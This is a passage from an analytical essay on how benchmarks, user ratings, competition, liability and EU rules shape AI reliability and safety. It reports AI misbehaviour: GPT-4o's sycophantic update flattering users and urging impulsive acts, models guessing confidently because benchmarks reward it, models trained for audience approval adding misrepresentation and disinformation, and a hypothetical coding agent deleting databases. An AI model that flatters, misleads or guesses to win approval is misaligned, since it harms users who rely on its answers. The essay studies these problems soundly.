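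A buyer's losses also imply a threshold. If a right answer is worth *V*, a wrong one costs *L*, and "I don't know" is worth nothing, the buyer wants an answer only when *p*, the probability that it is right, is greater than *L*/(*V* + *L*). For the refunds, that is 91%. Right-or-wrong grading sets the threshold at zero, which suits a person who can delete a bad email draft but not a company sending out money. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to fit the penalty to real harms, because these differ between users and tasks. They propose stating a threshold in each question of the established benchmarks, so that a good model can adjust to any threshold.

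Training can change how often a model guesses. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports an experiment that rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for answering correctly or expressing uncertainty. After training, the model declined 55.2% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, mostly ones it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, and wrong answers fell from roughly three quarters of all questions to about 27%. But the number of right answers fell slightly, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would have ranked the new version below the old one.

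*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on mathematics problems. Moderately rewarding models for answering "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

These experiments support the claim that rewards affect guessing, but neither they nor Kalai and colleagues measure how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from benchmarks. A company could train a model to guess on tests that reward guessing and to avoid guessing when a customer's money is at stake. That takes extra work, though, and wouldn't raise the model's benchmark score.

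### Answers that please

Companies also train a model on people's opinions of its answers. Typically, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the main model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces certain falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But raters can mark down only the errors they notice. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which can push a model towards detailed fabrications.

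A related failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of several changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had kept this behavior in check.

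Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and people liked the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, recognised the problem by Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

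An A/B test resembles a small market, and users in this one preferred the sycophantic version. A user who enjoys an answer can rate it highly at once. He may take months to discover that quitting his job on a chatbot's encouragement was a mistake, and he is unlikely to go back and change his rating. The same pressure could favour systems that only appear to follow instructions. OpenAI caught this update within days, partly through user feedback, because the change was so obvious, but a milder one might have lasted much longer.

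OpenAI has since changed how it decides on releases, or at least promised to. In May 2025 it said it was adding tests for sycophancy and would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results were good. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to give expert testers more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. Customers can't check most of this from outside, but they can check whether OpenAI lists known limitations when it announces an update, as it also promised.

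### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition for an audience makes models less honest. They used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are small by current standards at about 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay true to the source material.

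For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each commented on both and chose one. Each had a short biography, and the two that El and Zou print are for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. In one training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the version the majority preferred. The other method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked what the models wrote about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for five kinds of bad behaviour.

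Training usually helped the models win. After training with text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's in 55.9% of contests, and Qwen's social media posts won 57.5%. Bad behaviour increased in nine of ten comparisons. The table shows the share of outputs that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
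| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The paper's abstract leads with relative increases, which sound much more dramatic than the absolute ones. Its largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter, and its posts still became more popular. The abstract also pairs gains with harms from different experiments. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, but the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation reported alongside it comes from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's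 gain in votes with the harms measured in Qwen.

The models also did not win mainly by lying. Text feedback added misrepresentation to about one in 300 of Llama's sales pitches, far too few to explain a gain of almost six percentage points. Most of the improvement must have come from pitches that GPT-4o rated acceptable. Rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's misleading pitches from about nine in 1,024 to about fifteen, but its pitches won almost exactly half of their contests, so the extra falsehoods brought no competitive benefit.

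The automated checks were also crude. GPT-4o counted any number that wasn't in the source as disinformation, whether or not it was true, and missed false claims without numbers. One post it rightly flagged gave 80 deaths in a bombing where the article had said at least 78. The populism check looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which voters may dislike but aren't necessarily errors. When El and Zou compared 20 verdicts from each check with human judgments, most checks did well, but the one for unsafe encouragement missed several cases.

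El and Zou tested one of their simulated results on 38 people. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions by Llama, one written before training and one after training with text feedback, and were asked which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The statistical test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them. The participants also never received the product, whereas a customer who paid for a silicone watch case and got a plastic one could return it and leave a bad review.

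With a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, only some of the harms increased. Sales misrepresentation rose by an average of 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. The experiments therefore give fairly consistent evidence that training for approval increases exaggeration, and weaker evidence that it increases the other harms.

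None of the simulated audiences could look anything up. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can, and may punish a seller for making things up. They also expect AI agents to handle more purchases, with one agent writing the pitch and another deciding whether to buy. A buying agent that judged only the wording would reward the same exaggerations as the simulated shoppers did, but one that checked the pitch against the manufacturer's specifications could catch the false claim about silicone before its owner paid.

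## Does a race to be first favour speed over safety?

A company that expects buyers to discover its product's faults may still launch too early, because it fears that a rival will take the market first. Researchers have modelled this choice as a race since at least 2013. They disagree about whether greater danger slows the race down, largely because they make different assumptions about whom a disaster would hurt.

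### Trading safety for a lead

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its system avoids disaster with probability *s*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, explains that a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team dislikes a rival winning safely.

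Suppose enmity is at its maximum, so losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and everyone knows every team's ability. If the leader's ability is 0.7 and its closest rival's is 0.4, the rival can reach a score of 0.4 by giving up all safety. The leader has to keep its safety just below 0.3 to stay ahead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If a rival's safe victory were worth half as much to a team as its own, the rival would have less reason to gamble, and the leader could raise its safety to 0.6.

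Adding teams makes the race closer on average. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two best teams is one third when there are two teams and one sixth when there are five. The average chance of disaster at maximum enmity therefore rises from 67% to 83%.

Information about teams' abilities can also raise the risk. When no team knows any team's ability, including its own, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and five settle on 0.2. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five, both lower than when abilities are public. A leader that knows a rival is close behind gives up almost all its safety, while a team that doesn't know the gap keeps some in case the race isn't close.

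In 2020, The Anh Han and colleagues published an evolutionary version, in which companies copy strategies that have earned more instead of calculating their best move. Each round, a company develops either safely or unsafely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses that model's payoff rule with a benefit of 4 per round, which the companies share in proportion to their speed. Unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast, and safe ones pay a cost of 1. Two safe companies earn 1 each per round. Five safe companies lose 0.2 each, because each company's share of the benefit falls to 0.8 while its cost stays at 1. Five unsafe companies would earn 0.8 each.

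### Two firms deciding when to launch

In these early models a team chooses how careful to be, whereas *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when a firm launches. The paper starts with a single firm, which can launch its AI product in the first of two periods or hold it back for testing and perhaps launch it in the second. The product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a profit in each period it is on sale, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as it launches, and the firm pays for part of the damage.

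Launching in the first period reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can then withdraw an unsafe one to prevent further harm. A firm that waits runs a beta test (a trial before general release), which detects an unsafe product with probability β and never misidentifies a safe one as unsafe.

Suppose that the liability for a catastrophe equals one period's profit and that both periods count equally. With only one period, the firm would launch whenever λ, the probability that the product is unsafe, was below 50%. With two periods, a firm without a useful test launches immediately if λ is below 67%, because it learns from the launch whether to continue. A test changes this decision only if it catches more than half of unsafe products. If it catches 90%, the firm launches without testing only when λ is below 53%, and tests first when λ is between 53% and 91%.

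Choi and colleagues then add an identical rival. The two firms' chances of being unsafe may be correlated, since AI companies use similar methods and sometimes build on the same models. Firms that launch together split the market equally. A firm that launches safely in the first period while its rival waits has a first-mover advantage, because it keeps more than half the market (a share *k*) when the rival arrives.

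To see how it can start a race, suppose the whole market is worth $100 million per period, the liability is also $100 million, and λ is 55%. Suppose too that the test is perfect and that the two products are either both safe or both unsafe. The paper's formulas then give these expected profits for each firm.

| Share the first mover keeps | Launch early, rival waits | Both wait | Both launch early | Wait, rival launches early | Outcome |
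|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $26.0m | $22.5m | $17.5m | $9.0m | Both launch early |
| 70% | $21.5m | $22.5m | $17.5m | $13.5m | Either both launch early or both wait |
| 60% | $17.0m | $22.5m | $17.5m | $18.0m | Both wait |

At 80%, each firm does better by launching early whatever its rival does, so both launch early and each earns $5 million less than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

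At 70%, neither firm wants to launch early alone, but a firm that expects its rival to launch early earns more by doing the same ($17.5 million instead of $13.5 million). Both firms may therefore wait or both may launch early, depending on what they expect of each other. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both launch early, a race driven by FOMO, the "fear of missing out". It doesn't require either firm to be reckless, and a rumour about a rival's launch date might be enough to start it. At 60%, a firm prefers to wait even if its rival launches early.

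The incentive to race also depends on how similar the two products are. If the two firms' risks were independent, an 80% share would no longer force both firms to launch, although they could still race out of fear. A firm that waited would be more likely to find its rival gone in the second period, so it would have less to gain from launching first. Similar products are more likely to both be safe, in which case the firms have to compete for the same customers.

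### When firms wait too long

When the test is imperfect, a firm can also learn from a rival's launch, which gives it a reason to wait. Suppose that λ is 60%, the test catches three quarters of unsafe products, the first mover keeps 60% of the market, and the two products are again either both safe or both unsafe. If both firms launched early, each would expect to earn $10 million. But a firm that lets its rival go first expects $16 million, because it learns from the rival's launch whether its own product is safe before releasing it. A firm that launches alone expects $4 million. So both wait, and each earns about $6.9 million.

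Choi and colleagues show how the firms' behaviour changes as λ rises, assuming that the liability equals one period's profit and the periods count equally. If the first mover keeps 70% of the market, both firms launch immediately when λ is below 50%, which also maximises their joint profit. Between 50% and about 58%, a race to the bottom can occur. Between about 58% and 73%, the firms may launch too little in the first period. Above about 73%, both wait, as they would if they coordinated.

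Each distortion is possible within its range, but whether it occurs also depends on the test and on how similar the products are. The ranges are also based on the assumption that the firms avoid a race whenever racing and waiting are both possible outcomes and waiting is more profitable for both firms. Without that assumption, FOMO can start a race over a much wider range, including part of the range where the main distortion is too little entry.

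"Too little entry" here means too little to maximise the firms' joint profit, and the public may prefer that they wait. In the example where both firms waited, early launches would be better for society only if the total harm from an unsafe product were less than about 1.2 times the combined benefit to firms and customers in one period. If the harm were larger, the firms' reluctance to go first would benefit everyone else.

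Better testing doesn't always reduce the problem. When tests are poor, firms learn mainly by launching, so even two firms acting together might launch early. As tests improve, the firms would do better together by waiting, but each may still want to launch first. A regulator who gave firms better tests could therefore increase the number of cases in which they ignore the tests and race, even though the tests make launching early less attractive.

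The threshold is a 50% chance of disaster because the liability was set equal to the profit. That seems far too high for an ordinary product launch, but if the liability were nine times the profit, the threshold would fall to 10%. With that liability, a perfect test, identical risks and a first mover's share of 70%, two firms would race at a λ of 11%. Choi and colleagues find that setting the liability correctly can align the firms' joint interest with the public's, but competition can still make them race.

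Choi and colleagues give several reasons why the first-mover advantage in AI could be large. Early users supply data for improving the model, a lab with a better model can use it to develop the next one faster, and customers who have built a system into their work find it hard to switch. But they also cite economists who think the data advantage is weak when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops helping. The quick turnover of leading models on OpenRouter suggests a fairly small advantage for any single model, though customers may stay with a company longer than with one of its models.

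The model also assumes that one period on the market reveals everything about a product's safety. In practice, a product may cause harm for years before anyone traces the harm to it, and withdrawing the product may not stop the harm. If a firm couldn't withdraw an unsafe product, it would learn nothing useful by launching early, so it would have less reason to experiment on its customers.

### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

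*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that can pay to make their products safer, unlike those in Choi and colleagues' model. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides a fixed stock of resources, such as money or computing power, between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety makes "doom", an existential catastrophe, less likely if the firm succeeds.

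Splitting the industry into more firms raises the risk even if its total resources stay the same, because each firm spends a larger fraction of its resources on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a certain number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but the firms keep racing.

Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose two firms could build AGI, and it has a 40% chance of causing doom whoever builds it. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and each firm loses 200 if doom occurs. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. A firm that stays out while its rival wins expects −80. Both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each would rather be first than let the other be first. Dziuda gives the same reason in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. Firms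 suffer from doom whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

The critical number of firms also determines whether giving every firm more resources is safer. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make disaster less likely, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, they make disaster more likely. A policy that restricts computing power could therefore reduce risk in an industry with many developers and increase it in one with only a few.

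Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to go more slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. This gives companies a selfish reason to support common rules, and could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the same logic to a "suicide region", in which firms invest and launch as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect their decision because everyone suffers it equally. In the invented example, doubling the harm from the catastrophe would lower the payoffs from winning and losing by 80 each, so the payoff from winning would still be 60 higher.

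That argument assumes the rival would continue even if the first firm stopped. If the rival would stop too, stopping would leave the first firm at 0 instead of −20, so it would stop. The argument also depends on whether the firms are equally careful. If the rival's AGI had only a 10% chance of causing doom, losing would leave the first firm at −20, the same as winning, and it would have no reason to race.

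In other models, danger restrains firms. In Choi and colleagues' model, high risk stops both firms from launching early because a firm bears the loss from a catastrophe only if its own product causes it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which danger restrains two firms even though a disaster would harm both. Each firm chooses how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. They can race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

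Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace, because firms that hold back on condition that their rivals do the same need to know whether the rivals are cheating. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take more risk when they know more about each other. Those teams have no agreement to protect, so knowing their rivals' abilities only shows them how much safety they must give up to win.

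### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race game based on Han's earlier model. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. For example, a player earned 2.4 points by choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival, but 1 point if both chose Safe.

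Under Pham and colleagues' rules, the race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner, but not a loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their points, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

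The researchers had preregistered their main predictions. They expected people facing a higher maximum risk to choose Safe more often, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table shows a player's average winnings in a race of average length, which is nine rounds.

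| How the two players behave | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| This player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single Unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe, and it added at most 10 percentage points to the chance of a setback. Players in every group therefore had a strong reason to choose Unsafe at least once, and a rival who noticed had a strong reason to catch up. A small lead may be worth less in a real race.

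After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han used regressions to look for other patterns in 2,888 choices made by 338 participants from the second round onwards. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. In the two fullest versions of the analysis, the rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player in the baseline situation would choose Unsafe by about 1.8 or 1.9. People who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later, though this link was weaker in the fullest analysis.

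The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which the paper's title emphasises, is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) in the full analysis, which accounted for each player's first choice, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when that choice was left out. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Because this was one of several exploratory tests, a result just below the usual 0.05 threshold could easily be due to chance.

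Even the link with the rival's last move doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because the researchers didn't assign those moves at random. A new experiment could assign them at random by having a computer play the rival. The researchers also kept the competition the same in every group and changed only the risk, so their results can't show whether people would take fewer risks without a rival. The players also bore all the risk in the game, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when their failures would harm outsiders.

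Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players could always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with one of the two and then copy their rival. When higher-earning strategies spread quickly, always choosing Unsafe dominated at a maximum risk of 10%, starting Unsafe and then copying dominated at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying dominated at 90%. But the model fitted the participants' behaviour best when the pressure to adopt successful strategies was 200 times weaker and random changes of strategy were more common. The participants' choices may therefore be very noisy, and the good fit is only weak evidence that selection explains them.

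### Language models playing the race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game and added races with three to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they checked whether the models understood the game by asking 41 short questions about its rules, payoffs and current state.

Models could often recite the rules but lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate the expected payoff. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or relabelling the two choices could change what it did later, even though the game was the same. A model might therefore have often chosen Safe because of its label or an arithmetic mistake. This makes it hard to infer how cautious the models would be in a real race.

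The models also differed in how they responded to rivals and to their position, even some that chose Unsafe about equally often overall. In the larger races, Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern varied by model. This doesn't support the prediction that more rivals mean more risk, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the study was exploratory and some players didn't fully understand the game.

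### Does safety cost speed?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's or company's own interest, but it shares a central assumption with the view it criticises, that racing means sacrificing some safety for a competitive advantage. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman build this trade-off into their race model by subtracting safety from a team's score, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do so by making speed and safety compete for the same resources. In the experiment, the rules made Unsafe play faster. None of this work can show whether careful AI companies are slower in practice.

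A race to be first plausibly favours speed over safety in a single decision, because a company that spends another month testing a finished model releases it a month later. Over a longer period, though, a careless company may lose time fixing its own failures, as OpenAI did when it had to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and restore the old one.

Suppose a careless firm moves 1.5 steps per round and a careful one moves 1 step, as in the experiment, but each careless round has a 10% chance of causing a failure. If a failure takes five rounds to repair, the two firms are equally fast on average. If it takes eight, the careless firm is slower, averaging about 0.83 steps per round.

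A race rewards the firm that finishes first, which isn't always the firm that is fastest on average. If each failure takes eight rounds to repair and the finish line is ten steps away, a careless firm needs seven rounds without a failure to finish, while a careful one always takes ten. The careless firm has a 48% chance of avoiding failure and winning. If five careless firms race against one careful one, and their failures are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them finishes before the careful firm. An observer who looked only at the winner would conclude that careless firms are faster, although each one has a 52% chance of finishing behind the careful firm.

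The longer the race, the more likely a careless firm is to be delayed by failures. If the finish line is 100 steps away, a single careless firm beats the careful one only about 19% of the time. Delays caused by failure should therefore favour careful firms when customers keep choosing between them over many years, but help them less when one early success secures a lasting lead.

An error slows a firm in the race only if the firm itself loses time over it. A firm whose coding agent keeps deleting customers' databases has to stop and fix it, but a firm whose model has a hidden security hole can win before the hole causes any delay. Harm that nobody traces to the firm may never delay it. The errors that buyers are slowest to punish are therefore often the ones that delay the firm least.

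Safety work may also recover its cost by improving the product, although OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy shows that users don't always like the safer model best. When buyers notice and want the improvement, a later but more reliable product can win customers from the first mover. In the launch example, cutting the first mover's share from 80% to 60% ended the race to the bottom.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model assumes a fixed budget, but extra sales from safer products would bring back some of the money spent on safety. The company could then spend more on both speed and safety, though their results suggest that giving every firm more resources would make a crowded race more dangerous. Safety work that protects only people who aren't customers would bring in few extra sales, and it may take just as long as work that protects customers.

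## How do liability, insurance and regulation change what competition rewards?

A company gains few sales by protecting people who aren't its customers, but it may avoid a lawsuit. The company in the earlier example stopped at a failure rate of 0.1% because the next reduction would have cost it $5,000 a month and saved it only $900. If courts made it compensate outsiders for the $900 that each failure costs them, the same reduction would save it $9,000 a month, so it would go ahead. A rival that skipped the reduction could no longer undercut it on price, because it would save $5,000 and lose $9,000.

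This works only if most victims get paid. If only half of them do, cutting the failure rate saves the company an average of only $4,950, so the company leaves the rate at 0.1%.

### How much should the company pay?

Making a company pay for all the harm it causes can deter it too much from launching a product. Choi and colleagues derive the right amount of liability for a single firm whose product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns the firm a profit *B* and gives customers a surplus *C*, the product's worth to them beyond the price. An unsafe product does harm *D*, of which the firm pays *L*.

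The firm gains from launching if (1 − λ)*B* is greater than λ*L*. Society gains if (1 − λ)(*B* + *C*) is greater than λ*D*. In other words, the firm launches when the odds of an unsafe product, λ/(1 − λ), are below *B*/*L*, and society wants it to launch when they are below (*B* + *C*)/*D*. The two agree at every level of risk if these fractions are equal, which means that

(*D* − *L*)/*L* = *C*/*B*.

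The harm the firm doesn't pay for, divided by its liability, must equal the benefit it doesn't collect, divided by its profit.

Suppose the profit is $10 million, the consumer surplus $20 million and the total harm $90 million. Liability should then be $30 million, so that the ratio of uncovered harm to liability (60/30) equals the ratio of consumer surplus to profit (20/10). The firm then launches only when λ is below 25%, which is also when society expects to gain from a launch. With full liability of $90 million, the firm launches only when λ is below 10%. It would hold back a product with a 20% risk because it would expect to lose $10 million, even though society would expect to gain $6 million. Full liability deters too much here because the firm pays for all of the harm but receives only a third of the benefit.

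The same liability also gives the firm an incentive to test when testing is best for society. If a test catches 90% of unsafe products and two equal periods are at stake, both the firm and society prefer to launch immediately when λ is below 27%, to test first when it is between 27% and 77%, and not to launch when it is above 77%.

However, Choi and colleagues leave out spending on safety, and a liability of $30 million gives the firm too little reason to spend. Suppose a $3 million programme would cut the risk of harm, λ, from 5% to 1%. The programme would be worthwhile for society, which would gain $4.8 million from the lower risk, but the firm would gain only $1.6 million and turn it down. With full liability, the firm would gain $4 million and pay for the programme. No single level of liability therefore gets both the release decision and the safety decision right. Full liability combined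 with a $20 million reward for a safe product would, because the firm would then bear all of the harm and receive all of the benefit.

Price competition makes the conflict worse. If it cut the profit to $2 million and raised the consumer surplus to $28 million, liability under the formula would be $6 million. The firm would receive a fifteenth of the value of any safety improvement, compared with a third before. Courts don't use this formula. They usually start from what the victim lost. The formula would also be hard to apply, because nobody knows the consumer surplus or the possible harm of a new AI system with much confidence.

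The right liability also does not stop two firms from racing for a first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-source models, because cheap alternatives make an early lead less valuable. But if many companies build on the same open model, their risks become more alike, which makes a race more likely according to the paper's own analysis. Choi and colleagues think direct regulation may be necessary where fear of missing out drives the race.

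### Companies that never pay the bill

A company can't lose more than it has, a limit the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Judgment-proof people and firms, meaning those too poor to pay what a court orders, take too little care and engage too much in risky activities because they would pay for only part of the harm. In the example above, a firm with assets of $15 million would launch at any risk below 40%, even though it would be liable for $30 million. Raising the harm and the liability tenfold wouldn't change its decision.

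This gives companies with little to lose a competitive advantage. A start-up with few assets can skip precautions that a large company needs to protect its own money, and so charge less.

Liability is similarly reduced when the cause of a harm is hard to trace. If only one victim in four can prove what happened, a company expects to pay for a quarter of the harm. Courts could in principle correct for this by awarding four times the loss, but they would need to know how many victims never came forward. Multiplied damages would also bankrupt small companies sooner.

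Contracts can remove much of a supplier's remaining liability. Software suppliers commonly cap what they owe a business customer, often at about a year's fees. A company that pays $1 per refund for an AI agent to process 10,000 refunds a month spends $120,000 a year. If the agent destroys records worth $2 million, such a cap leaves the company with $1.88 million of the loss. The company agreed to the contract and may have received a lower price in return, so this loss isn't an external harm. But a buyer who can't see how often the system fails doesn't know how large that discount should be.

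People who haven't signed the contract can still sue, but they often sue the business that used the system rather than the one that built it. In 2024, for example, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. An airline can switch suppliers or check the chatbot's answers, but it usually can't retrain the model. The developer then loses money only if the airline switches suppliers.

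### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that an injured person must prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

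A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody can reasonably expect a chatbot never to be wrong, so an error doesn't by itself make it defective. Courts will have to decide how often, and how badly, an AI system can fail before it counts as defective. Until they do, developers can only guess how much liability a given error rate brings.

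Several of the rules deal with errors that appear late or are hard to trace. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise from later updates, or from a system's continued learning while they control it. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that they can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update, and that a hacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what they owe. This gives companies a reason to fix security holes that their customers haven't noticed. Victims must sue within three years of learning of the damage, and normally within ten years of the product's release, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear.

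A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company hand over evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the company then has to rebut the presumption. Good test records make that easier, so the rule may reward careful testing. In Germany's version, courts can also order third parties, such as suppliers and market regulators, to disclose evidence, but they don't presume a defect if a third party refuses, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

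The directive has large gaps. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or for damage to property or data that isn't used only for work. A business whose coding agent deletes its live database therefore has no claim under these rules, and neither does one that loses money on wrong refunds. A patient whose health declines after an insurer's system wrongly refuses treatment might have one, if he can link the injury to a defect in the software. The directive mostly leaves business losses to contracts and adds some protection for people who had no contract to negotiate.

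Companies also keep a defence for defects that were impossible to discover given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Since developers can't always predict how a new model will behave, this could excuse some of the most surprising failures. But a company can't escape liability by skipping tests that others know how to run, because the standard is what could be discovered with existing knowledge. Countries may limit or drop the defence.

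Products released before the deadline stay under the old rules, although Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial update can bring them under the new ones. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable, so using a free model to save money may expose it to a risk that the model's developer doesn't share.

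Many countries are late in adopting the rules. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, while 13 of the 27 member states had reported no significant progress. Germany then published its law on 27 October 2026. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Someone injured in a late country generally can't sue a private company on the basis of the directive alone, so the new incentive will begin on different dates across Europe.

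European lawmakers also disagree about whether to revive separate AI liability rules. One Green member of the European Parliament argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products too. Its consultation runs until January 2027 and it expects to report late that year, so any new law is still some time away.

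American states have used consumer protection law to challenge claims about safety. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 for allegedly misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Texas followed nine days later with a suit that also concerns ChatGPT's reliability. The courts haven't decided these cases. If the states win, exaggeration will cost companies more, so buyers could more easily believe a company that honestly advertises a low error rate. Companies could also respond by saying less about reliability.

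### Insurance as a price for errors

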